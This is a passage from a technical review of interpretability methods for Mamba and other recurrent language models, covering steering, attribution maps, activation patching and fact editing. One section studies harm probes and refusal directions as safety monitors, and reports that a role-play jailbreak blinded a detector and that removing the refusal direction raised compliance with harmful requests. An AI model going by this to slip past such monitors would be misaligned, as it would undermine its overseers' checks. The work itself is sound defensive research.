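2. Within layer 20 they look for activations that vary strongly with the step size. They find 668 out of 768.
3. They set each of these to zero in turn and measure the loss in next-token accuracy. For 435 of them the loss is at least 2%, and for another 155 there is little change.
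4. They multiply the 435 by 5 and the 155 by 2. A search on the Pile supplied these factors.

This raised performance by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks, without further tuning for each task. The conference abstract by Mohan and colleagues lists five models, and the full paper lists seven. The seven seem to include the steered Mamba and Stable-Mamba, a redesigned version the team trained from scratch. The small Mamba's score on finding one fact in a text of about 1,000 tokens rose from 84% to 92%.

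The bottleneck explanation is less convincing than the gains. The 590 amplified activations make up three quarters of the layer, a large share for a bottleneck. In a test comparing steering targets, amplifying them left accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval at 72.5%, the same as without steering, and the alternatives lowered it. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports its largest improvement on IFEval. The conference slides by Mohan and colleagues also equate low entropy with a bottleneck, although the diagnosis rests on a peak.

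There is better evidence that layer 20 is unusual. Disabling it changed the model's output hundreds of times more than disabling either neighbouring layer, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to the slides, five sizes of Mamba have a similar layer at 83 to 90% of their depth, and a bias term in the step size makes it unusual.

Mohan and colleagues also compared the small Mamba with GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size. They disturbed activations related to factual knowledge and measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and record labels. Perplexity rose for all nine in Mamba, by between 46% and 475%, but fell for seven in GPT-2. They conclude that Mamba keeps its knowledge in relatively few, overlapping groups of activations. GPT-2 has no step size, so it is unclear whether the two models were damaged equally. In another test, small changes to the hidden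 activations affected Mamba's output scores about four times as much as GPT-2's. But the larger Mamba in Paulo and colleagues' experiment responded less to steering than its transformer counterpart, so this sensitivity doesn't make Mamba easy to steer.

### Where a Mamba model registers harm

Refusal is the behaviour most directly relevant to safety. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in transformers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) looked for such a direction in models that move information between tokens without attention. They worked mainly on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state space model with safety training.

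They first trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts at several points inside the Mamba block. The prompts had matching sentence structure and similar wording, so a probe given only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

| Part of the block | Role | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Sets how strongly the token writes into the state | 0.95 |
| B | Sets how the input enters the state | 0.79 |
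| C | Sets how the layer reads its output from the state | 0.78 |
| Mixer output | What the block adds to the residual stream | 0.99 |

Harm was also readable from the step size, which has no counterpart in a transformer, in five base Mamba models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with scores between 0.89 and 0.99. The step size looks convenient to monitor, though the model can refuse without the harm signal in it. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant average, a probe could still read harm perfectly from the mixer output, and the refusal rate hardly moved (91.7% before and 95.8% after, on only 24 replies). The harm signal therefore reaches the output by other routes too.

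Codestral-Mamba, a code model built on Mamba-2, shows the same gap between probing and steering. A probe on its mixer output scored 1.00, but no steering strength made the model refuse coherently. It has had little safety training and rarely refuses even without steering.

### A rotation from Llama to Mamba

To test whether the two architectures represent harm in the same way, Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba. They then looked for the matrix R that brings Llama's activations X_s closest to Falcon-Mamba's activations X_t:

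minimise ‖R X_s − X_t‖ subject to RᵀR = I

The condition makes R a rotation (or a reflection), which preserves lengths and angles. An unrestricted linear map could stretch some directions and flatten others, and so might construct Falcon-Mamba's harm direction from unrelated information. After the rotation, a harm probe trained on Llama scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, as high as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. When the rotation came from mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33.

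The test is less strict than the word "rigid" suggests. Bosco and Srinivasan first rescale every dimension of both spaces, and without that step the refusal directions line up much less well. They also fitted the rotation, which has more than 8 million free parameters in 4,096 dimensions, to at most 250 pairs of prompts. If both models separate harmful from harmless prompts, some rotation will probably line up the two groups even if their representations share no finer structure. Mismatching the prompts may also mix the two groups, so a control that pairs harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts would be more informative.

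A test on unseen kinds of harm partly answers this objection. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the probes and the rotation on seven of the eight prompt categories and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each category. Falcon-Mamba's own probe and the one transferred from Llama both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, they scored 0.78 and 0.75 respectively. This shared weakness suggests that the models have more in common than a single boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

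A transferred probe can help when labelled examples are scarce. With 64 labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, a direction carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unseen category, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A direction estimated from those 64 prompts alone caught 62.8%. This comparison used a more flexible linear map instead of the rotation. The advantage disappeared when the labelled prompts already covered the kind of harm in the test.

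The Llama probe also scored 1.00 on plain prompts with RWKV-6 and with Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, but detectors on both models failed under harder conditions. A well-known role-play jailbreak reduced the detection rate on RWKV-6 from 100% to zero for both the native and the transferred detector. The detector at Zamba2's Mamba layers flagged every harmless prompt that came in a jailbreak template, even after training on such examples. The same training fixed the problem at Zamba2's attention layers. A near-perfect score on plain prompts is weak evidence that a detector will work in practice.

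Removing the transferred direction made models comply with harmful requests more often than removing a random direction did. The difference was clear in Falcon-Mamba and at Zamba2's Mamba layers, smaller in RWKV-6, and inconclusive at Zamba2's attention layers.

### Estimating the direction at the write site

Bosco and Srinivasan's most practical claim concerns the write site, which is a layer's output before it is added to the residual stream. They use the mixer output in Falcon-Mamba and the attention output in a transformer. They estimate the refusal direction there as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A detector checks each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt as harmful, the system adds the direction throughout the reply.

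Attack success is the share of harmful requests that still get an unsafe answer. On one family of jailbreaks, it fell from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba and from 98% to 14% on the transformer Mistral-7B. The effect was weaker on RWKV-6, where it fell from 47.5% to 27.5% on just 40 prompts. On Zamba2, it fell from 31.7% to 0% at the attention layers and to 5% at the Mamba layers, but the Mamba layers can't be used because the detector is unreliable there.

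As a defence, steering did no better than a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector. It also worked only for short replies. The figures above are for 64-token replies. At 256 tokens, only about a tenth of Falcon-Mamba's steered replies to these attacks were coherent, and no steering strength both stopped the attacks and kept the text coherent.

A further experiment separated the place where they estimated the direction from the place where they added it, with a push of the same absolute size in each row:

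| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The first two results for Falcon-Mamba must match. A Mamba block adds only its mixer output to the residual stream, so adding a vector just before or just after that sum gives the same total. The third row is the main evidence. The direction from the residual stream made Falcon-Mamba's text degenerate into repetition, which the judge model classified as unsafe.

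Simple algebra helps to explain the difference. Because the stream is a running sum, the difference in means after layer l is a sum as well:

d_stream = d_0 + d_1 + … + d_l

where d_0 comes from the embedding and each later term from one layer's output. A direction estimated in the stream mixes a layer's own contribution with every earlier difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences in topic and wording. At the write site only the last term remains.

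### Why steering in the residual stream also worked

Paulo and colleagues estimated their steering vectors in the residual stream, and these did shift the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they overlap so little. In Paulo and colleagues' smaller pair of models, refusal was one of the behaviours that steering hardly changed, and steering worked no better on the transformer than on Mamba.

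Steering strength also matters. In a finer sweep, Bosco and Srinivasan found that a direction from the residual stream works at low strength. On Falcon-Mamba, steering at 5% of the activation's length lowered attack success from 100% to 82.5% and left the text intact, while steering at 20% broke nearly all the text. Llama-3.1 had a similarly narrow range, in which attack success fell from 27.5% to 7.5%. Paulo and colleagues tried a range of multipliers and reported the best layer for each, so they were likely to find such a range if one existed. They also measured the probability of a single answer letter, which can shift without any risk of the text becoming incoherent. Bosco and Srinivasan needed a coherent refusal of 64 tokens under attack, and their gate on Falcon-Mamba steered eight layers at once.

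The choice of prompts may be the most important difference. Paulo and colleagues compared identical questions that differ only in the answer letter, so most of the unwanted terms in the sum above cancel. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the refusal direction from harmful requests and ordinary instructions, which differ in much more than harm. If this explanation is right, closely matched pairs should yield a usable refusal direction in the residual stream too. The directions that Bosco and Srinivasan transferred to RWKV-6 and Zamba2 are already some evidence for this, because they estimated them in Llama's residual stream.

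RWKV-6 doesn't fit this account. Steering its residual stream with a vector four times the stream's own length didn't change attack success, and neither did a random vector of the same length. Much smaller vectors made the other models produce gibberish, so a fault in the intervention is as plausible an explanation as a real property of the architecture. The write site is the safer place to estimate a direction when moving a monitor or steering vector to a recurrent model, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the only one.

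## Tracing an output back to earlier tokens without attention maps

Steering shows how a direction affects a model's behaviour, but not which part of the text led to that behaviour. An investigator who finds that a model has followed a hidden instruction will want to know which earlier tokens were responsible. In a transformer, the attention weights give a first clue with little extra work. A recurrent layer with a linear state update has no attention weights, so a researcher has to reconstruct equivalent ones.

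### Unrolling the recurrence

The method is to substitute the update h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t into itself until only inputs remain. If the state starts at zero, the output becomes a sum with one term for each token so far:

y_t = Σ_(s ≤ t) C_t (A_t A_(t-1) … A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

Everything in front of x_s is the weight of token s on output t: how strongly the token entered the state, how much of it each later token kept, and how the layer read the state at the end. Take again the state of a single number with inputs 2, 0 and 1, keep factors 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and B and C equal to 1:

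| Token | Input | Weight on the third output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contributions sum to 1.9, exactly the state that the step-by-step calculation gave.

Token 2 has a larger weight than token 1 but contributes nothing, because its input is zero. It still affects the output, which would have been 1.1 if the keep factor at token 2 had been 0.1 instead of 0.9. In Mamba, each token helps set its own keep factor through the step size. The unrolled sum treats those factors as fixed, so it leaves out each token's effect on how much of the earlier state is kept.

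### Mamba's hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arranged these weights in a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and treated it as an attention map. In their plots, the maps of a small Mamba look much like those of a Pythia transformer, although the numbers behave differently. In both models, links between distant tokens appear in the deeper layers.

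Mamba has one map per channel, whereas a transformer has one per attention head. That is 384 maps per layer in a tiny vision Mamba and 3 in a comparable transformer. Mamba's weights also don't sum to 1. In the example they sum to 1.95, so a weight of 0.5 is not half of the total. Because B and C can have either sign, a weight can be negative, which an attention weight cannot. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, so their pictures don't show the sign. Each weight also depends on all the tokens in between, because their keep factors multiply into it.

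To get a single map for a whole model, Ali and colleagues average the maps of all channels in each layer, add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together. A second version, Mamba-Attribution, also uses gradients, so its map depends on the answer being explained. They tested both on image classifiers by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Simply averaging the layer maps gave 17.3 for Mamba and 20.7 for the transformer, while the gradient versions gave 16.6 and 15.4. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, where higher is better, the transformer scored higher with every method (48.1 to 39.6 for the gradient versions). The scores show that the maps contain usable information, but they can't rank the two architectures because Mamba may just be more sensitive to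 black patches, as Ali and colleagues suggest.

*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) uses the same unrolling to decide which video tokens a hybrid model can drop.

### What the map leaves out

Hidden attention covers only the scan. It leaves out the convolution, the SiLU activation function applied to the convolution's result, and the output gate. SiLU multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the number. A large weight on token 12 therefore applies to a blend of token 12 and its neighbours, and the gate may then shrink the scan's output to almost nothing.

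*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) included most of these parts in the map and extended it to RWKV and other gated recurrent networks. This version outperformed the original Mamba formulation. Two other teams rebuilt the calculation in different ways.

### MambaLRP: passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the model's output score and hands it back through the layers in shares until it reaches the input tokens. Its main rule is conservation: the shares must add up to the same total at every layer. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began with the simplest version, which multiplies each input by its gradient, and found three places in the Mamba block where the total changes:

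- The output gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If they are 3x and 2x, the output at x = 1 is 6, but the gradient times the input is 12. MambaLRP halves the relevance here.
- SiLU's multiplier depends on the input as well. MambaLRP treats it as a constant.
- So do A, B and C in the scan, and MambaLRP treats them as constants too.

With A, B and C held constant, the gradient of the scan's output with respect to a token equals the unrolled weight. MambaLRP therefore includes the hidden attention weights and also covers the rest of the block. It has the same limitation as hidden attention, since its scan rule gives token 2 no credit for preserving token 1.

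To test faithfulness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked the input step by step, once from the most relevant token down and once from the least relevant up, and recorded the model's score for its predicted class. The area between the two curves is large when the ranking matches what the model uses. These are the results for Mamba 2.8B on four text tasks:

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Inference between sentences | Emotions in tweets |
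|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −1.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 4.31 |
| Hidden attention, layers multiplied | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 3.85 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 5.09 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 5.64 |

MambaLRP also ranked first on the two smaller Mambas and on a vision model. The comparison with hidden attention is slightly less reliable on text, because no code for that method was available and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own implementation. The scan rule accounts for most of the gain. On film reviews, the score for the smallest Mamba falls from 1.98 to 0.58 without the scan rule, to 1.72 without the gate rule, and to 1.94 without the SiLU rule.

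An example from the MambaLRP paper shows why an investigator might want to trace an output back to earlier tokens. A Mamba model had to find a pass-key, 6300, in a long text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". It answered correctly, but MambaLRP traced the second half of the answer to the room number. An accuracy score would have counted this as a success. The attribution could itself be wrong, which an investigator could check by changing the room number and running the prompt again.

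### LATIM: splitting the output by token

A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels each, which makes about 49,000 hidden-attention maps for a single prompt. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) is designed to give one map per layer. It rewrites the block's output at token i as a sum of vectors, one for each token up to i. The convolution is linear, so it splits exactly into these parts. The gate and Mamba-2's extra normalisation can be treated as fixed multipliers once the model has processed the text. Only the SiLU activation can't be split exactly, because it is nonlinear. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. LATIM applies SiLU to each token's part separately, so the sum only approximates the block's output.

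They could measure how much that error matters, because a Mamba without the SiLU activation function has none. They trained such a model further and fine-tuned it for translation. It scored 83.3 for translation quality, compared with 83.4 for the model with SiLU, and its maps matched the reference word alignments about equally well. A developer who wanted exact maps could apparently have them with little loss in translation quality, at least at 370 million parameters.

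The last step turns each vector into a number. The simplest method uses the vector's length. ALTI measures how much the output would change without the vector, and ALTI-Logit traces the vector's effect on the predicted token's score through all layers.

For a test with a known answer, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good map should link each copied token to its original. MambaLRP exists only for Mamba-1, and higher is better throughout:

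| Method | AUROC, Mamba-1 | Average precision, Mamba-1 | AUROC, Mamba-2 | Average precision, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LATIM, length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

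Another test compared the maps with reference alignments between German sentences and their English translations. For the smallest Mamba-1, the error rate at the best layer was 0.46 for LATIM and 0.84 for hidden attention. But among methods that cover the whole model, MambaLRP had a lower error rate (0.50) than LATIM's version (0.68). Much of LATIM's advantage therefore depends on knowing which layer to use, and someone investigating an unfamiliar output has no reference alignment to help them choose.

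### When a map explains a prediction

MambaLRP scores best on the masking test that its own team ran but worst on copying, where its AUROC is worse than guessing. Masking measures how much tokens affect the output, though it requires feeding the model damaged text. The copying and translation tests check whether the attribution map highlights the tokens a person would expect. The effect on the output matters more for an investigation, so I would give more weight to the masking results.

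A more direct experiment transfers parts of the computation from one input to another. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) ran clip B through VideoMamba, a video classifier, while freezing some quantities at their values for clip A. When they froze only the output gate, the model predicted A's class for 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When they instead froze the step size and the parameters B and C, which together fix every hidden-attention map in the model, those figures were 2% and 0%. Importing A's maps still disrupted the original prediction, lowering the correlation with clip B's original scores from 1 to about 0.3. The maps seem to govern where information comes from, while the gate seems to carry much of its content. The experiment doesn't show that the scan is unimportant, because it used only 40 pairs per dataset and each gate's input comes from a residual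 stream that already contains the output of earlier scans.

Relevance scores can also reflect a token's position rather than its content. When Trędowicz and colleagues fed VideoMamba pure noise, MambaLRP's relevance scores still followed the order of the frames, with a correlation of −0.72 on one model and −0.51 on another. The first frame, which VideoMamba's backward scan processes last, scored highest. This pattern may accurately reflect the model, which forgets older tokens, but an investigator can't learn anything about the clip from it. Their own method, READ, unrolls the recurrence only at the position the classifier uses for its prediction, and reduced these correlations to +0.07 and −0.29. READ identified important frames better than MambaLRP on two of three datasets, but was worse at identifying important regions within frames. It also needs far less memory than full hidden attention,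 which would take 1.3 terabytes for one 16-frame clip.

Falcon-Mamba-7B shows the opposite distortion. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that its hidden attention concentrates on the first token, more strongly in deeper layers. Transformers do this too. In a comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the first token received 46.7% of attention. The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is useful. Mamba's weights don't have to sum to 1, so its concentration on the first token needs another explanation.

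Even a perfect counterpart to attention would be subject to the long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found no consistent correlation, and shuffling or deliberately altering the weights often left the output almost the same. If very different weights give the same output, it is hard to see how the original weights explain it.

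Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what "explanation" means. They trained whole models to produce misleading weights and found that those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic task, so the learned weights evidently contain information that the substitutes lack. Their reply supports treating attention as evidence about a model, but not as proof of why it gave a particular answer, and the same applies to hidden attention. A map is a good way to choose which passages to delete or alter before running the model again. Knocking out individual links between tokens tests the map even more directly.

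### Nonlinear recurrences and Gated DeltaNet

Unrolling requires the update to be linear in the old state, so a tanh in the update breaks it. Suppose contributions of 2 and 1 are added together and passed through a tanh, giving tanh(3) = 0.995. The contribution of 2 alone would have given 0.964, but removing it from the pair lowers the result by only 0.233. Both figures are reasonable measures of how much the 2 mattered, and neither is a fixed weight times an input. Methods for older recurrent networks such as the LSTM therefore need a rule for dividing the total among the contributions.

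The problem persists after training. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives settings under which gated recurrent networks compute linear attention exactly. Linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates learned to behave this way, but LSTMs and the related GRUs did not.

Gated DeltaNet remains linear in its state, so it does unroll. Applying its state to a query q_t gives

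o_t = Σ_(s ≤ t) v_s · β_s k_sᵀ M_(s+1) … M_t q_t, with M_r = α_r (I − β_r k_r k_rᵀ)

Everything after v_s multiplies out to a single number, so each head still has one weight for each pair of tokens. But the erasing step makes these weights harder to interpret. For example, if an earlier token has the key (1, 0) and the query is (0, 1), their dot product is 0. A later token with the key (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1 erases along its own key, which overlaps both. With no decay and full writing, the earlier token then gets a weight of −0.48 instead of 0.

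Credit can also be assigned in more than one fair way. One way, used in the formula, is to credit a token with its whole value and attribute any erasure of that value to later tokens. Another is to credit the token only with the difference between its value and what the state already held under its key.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original context and once with the context tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the context tokens, working backwards through both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. Because it compares two complete runs instead of using fixed weights, it also counts changes in the gates, so a token can receive credit for preserving or erasing another.

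Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, DeltaTrace ranked every supporting sentence within the top 30% of the text in 95.8% of cases, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. When the model had to look up eight keys at once, DeltaTrace placed only 14.6% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 10.7% for FlashTrace. When the top-ranked tokens were masked, the response's probability fell faster with DeltaTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. This test probably favours DeltaTrace, because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison. The scores are also for the whole model, so they don't show how accurate the tracing is within the recurrent layers alone.

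## Finding stored facts and circuits by intervention

Researchers find out which components a model needs by changing its activations or weights and comparing the results, whereas attribution methods divide up the credit for an output the model has already produced. In transformers, interventions have shown where a model recalls a fact and which components carry out simple tasks. They also work on Mamba, but a change to its running state is harder to confine.

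### Patching a running state

Activation patching needs two prompts with different answers. It saves an activation from the model's run on one prompt and inserts it into the run on the other. If this moves the model's answer towards the first prompt's answer, the activation carries information that affects the answer.

In a transformer, a patch at one token also affects later tokens, but it reaches each through a separate attention link, which the experimenter can cut by setting its weight to zero. In a recurrent layer, all later tokens read the same state. The earlier one-number state, with inputs 2, 0 and 1 and keep factors 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, took the values 2, 1.8 and 1.9. Patching the first input to 4 changes these values to 4, 3.6 and 2.8. To cut only the link from token 1 to token 3 in the unpatched run, the experimenter has to leave the states unchanged and subtract token 1's share,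 0.9, from the third output. The unrolled recurrence gives this share exactly.

Blocking a token's direct contribution to the state doesn't remove all of its information, because a convolution mixes neighboring tokens before the scan. In Mamba 2.8B, the convolution blends each token with the three before it, so information from token 1 also enters the state through tokens 2, 3 and 4. The SiLU function that follows is nonlinear, which makes these indirect contributions hard to calculate and remove. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) first tried subtracting only the direct contribution and found that the model could often still refer to the blocked token. A cruder option is to replace the whole state, as Afendulev and colleagues did when they paired one context's recurrent state with another's KV cache.

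### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with Pythia 2.8B on 400 facts, such as the sport that Michael Jordan played. They proceeded as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" and they save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the name with "Pelé", so the answer changes from basketball to soccer.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted prompt but restore one activation from the clean run.

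They scored each activation by how much of the lost probability it brought back:

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If "basketball" had a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the indirect effect would be 0.5.

Restoring the residual stream recovered the answer at two places: the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The shift from the first place to the second is abrupt. Restoring the stream at the last token of the prompt has little effect up to about layer 46 of 64, but recovers the answer completely after that. Earlier work on GPT models found the same two sites, and the division between them is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

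Mamba's components are less clearly split between the two sites than a transformer's. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the early site and attention outputs at the late one. Like attention outputs, the output of Mamba's scan has a strong effect only at the late site. But no part of the Mamba block acts only at the early site, where one would expect the model to look up the fact. The output gate comes closest, though its effect is very weak.

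Sharma and colleagues then restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding one component at its corrupted values. Fixing the block's output this way had the largest effect, as expected, because it also blocks the contributions of the gate and the scan. The gate had the next largest effect, followed by the scan. To isolate the final projection, they subtracted the effects of the scan and the gate from that of the whole output, and a large effect remained at the early site. However, the block multiplies the scan by the gate, so restoring both can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone. The remaining effect may therefore come from this interaction rather than from the projection.

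They also tested how simply the model extracts a fact from the subject's activation. For 10 of 26 relations, such as a country's capital, a single linear map could replace the rest of the computation and still give the right answer more than half the time. In Pythia, this worked for 11 relations. The method worked poorly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

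Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes a fact in the weights themselves. It treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table, like the state matrices of recurrent layers. The key k is the matrix's input at the subject's last token. Gradient descent then finds an output v that makes the model give the new answer, for instance that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. The edit has the form

W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ, with uᵀk = 1

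so that W′k = v. Inputs at right angles to u keep their old outputs. If u equals k and has length 1, this is the same arithmetic as a full write in DeltaNet, applied once to the weights instead of at each token to the state.

ROME edits a fact stored in a transformer by changing an MLP matrix. Mamba has no MLP, so Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on three projections in the Mamba block: the one that feeds the convolution and scan, the one that feeds the gate, and the final one. They tested whether each of 2,000 edits made the new answer more probable than the old one, still worked when the prompt was rephrased, and left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

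Editing any of the three matrices gave high combined scores over a range of early and middle layers, much as editing MLP matrices does in Pythia. Editing the final projection worked best. Scores for the final and gate projections dropped after about layer 43, close to where the subject's token stops mattering. Early-layer edits to the scan's input projection generalised poorly to rephrasings, and edits to the gate projection failed abruptly at some middle layers.

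A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited matrix stored the fact. Editing any of three different matrices, at many different layers, can insert the same new fact, and the original presumably wasn't stored in all of them. Earlier work on transformers also found that the places patching identifies aren't always the best places to edit. Having many workable places to edit helps with correcting a fact, but it is less useful for establishing which facts a model has stored.

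### Blocking information between tokens

Information still leaked through when a single link between tokens was cut, so Sharma and colleagues blocked each chosen token from all later ones. They did this in ten layers at a time, replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. Blocking the subject reduced the probability of the right answer most in the early layers, where the model has to assemble names that span several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where the fact apparently travels to the end of the prompt. Blocking the words that state the relation, such as "professionally played", reduced that probability by up to half in the early-middle layers.

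In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut the link between two tokens by setting its hidden-attention weight to zero, in nine layers at a time. They tested 672 facts that all the models they compared knew. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the links from the subject to the last token did the most damage in the later middle layers, as it did in the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

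Information can still leak through the convolution, so a link may matter even if blocking it doesn't change the answer. If the answer gets worse despite the leak, the link mattered. The finding about the subject is therefore more reliable than the finding that Mamba, unlike the transformers, hardly depends on the first token. The first-token finding also seems to conflict with the large first-token weights in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, but they can both be true because a large weight may carry little information relevant to the answer.

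Findings on the relation words also appear to conflict. Endy and colleagues, who cut only the links from these words to the last token, found that GPT-2 needs those links in early layers and the Mamba models need them only in late layers. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the relation words hurt Mamba in early-middle layers. These results could both hold if Mamba first passes information about the relation from word to word in the middle of the prompt and delivers it to the last token later.

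They also divided Mamba's features by how quickly they fade. Cutting only the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, and cutting the fastest third did little. This is expected because, over five tokens, a keep factor of 0.9 preserves 59% of a signal and one of 0.3 preserves 0.2%. The result is therefore a useful check that the method measures what it should.

In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained. Removing the link puts the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, so its outputs there may be poor evidence of how it normally works, and the result is not enough to conclude that the link normally hides the answer.

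### The indirect object circuit

Researchers also use interventions to look for circuits. A standard test of whether they can find one is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used a harder version with three names on a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. The model answers about 96% of these prompts correctly.

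Three experiments by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso pointed to layer 39. Replacing a layer's input with the input from a prompt with a different name had the largest effect at layers 0 and 39. The same two layers stood out when they set each layer's output to zero. In the third experiment, they fed every layer's convolution with activations from the altered prompt, so no layer could pass task-relevant information between tokens. They then restored the layers one by one, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they restored. Layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of these sets, so it probably works mostly within single tokens.

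In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward before the scan stores it. Patching the parts of the convolution that read the current token, the previous token and the one before that showed that the names entered through the part that reads the previous token. It is unknown why the layer does this.

The stored names can be changed using the scan's average input for each name and position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions but much less so with the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. An earlier layer has probably marked the repeats, because layer 39's convolution reaches back only two tokens in practice, which is too few to detect a repeated name.

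Layer 39 delivers its result only at the last token. Removing its outgoing connections at all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8% in a pared-down version of the model. How the earlier layers mark the repeats and how the later layers turn the result into a name are still open questions.

The pared-down model came from edge attribution patching, a method for estimating the importance of all connections between layers at once. Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can treat each earlier layer's output as a separate connection into each later layer. Patching the connection from layer i to layer j changes layer j's input by the difference between i's corrupted and clean outputs. Multiplying this difference by the gradient of the task score estimates the effect without a separate run for each connection:

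attribution(i → j, t) = Σ_d (corrupted output_i − output_i)_(t,d) × (gradient at input_j)_(t,d)

Here t is the token position and d indexes the numbers in the vector. The usual version also sums over t and gives one score per connection. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the positions separate, so they could distinguish a connection that matters at a name from one that matters at the end of the prompt. The formula doesn't have to treat the recurrence specially, because the gradient at token t already includes all of the token's effects on later tokens through the state. The prompts must have their names at the same positions.

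*Towards Universality* (2024) used a related method, path patching, on the states of another Mamba model while it performed induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text). Again a single layer, layer 17, had by far the largest effect.

### The state sink

The set of important components that these searches find may not be the only circuit behind a behavior. Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* on what they call the state sink, the unusually large step size in Mamba models at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. Transformers have a rough counterpart in heads that put much of their attention on the first token.

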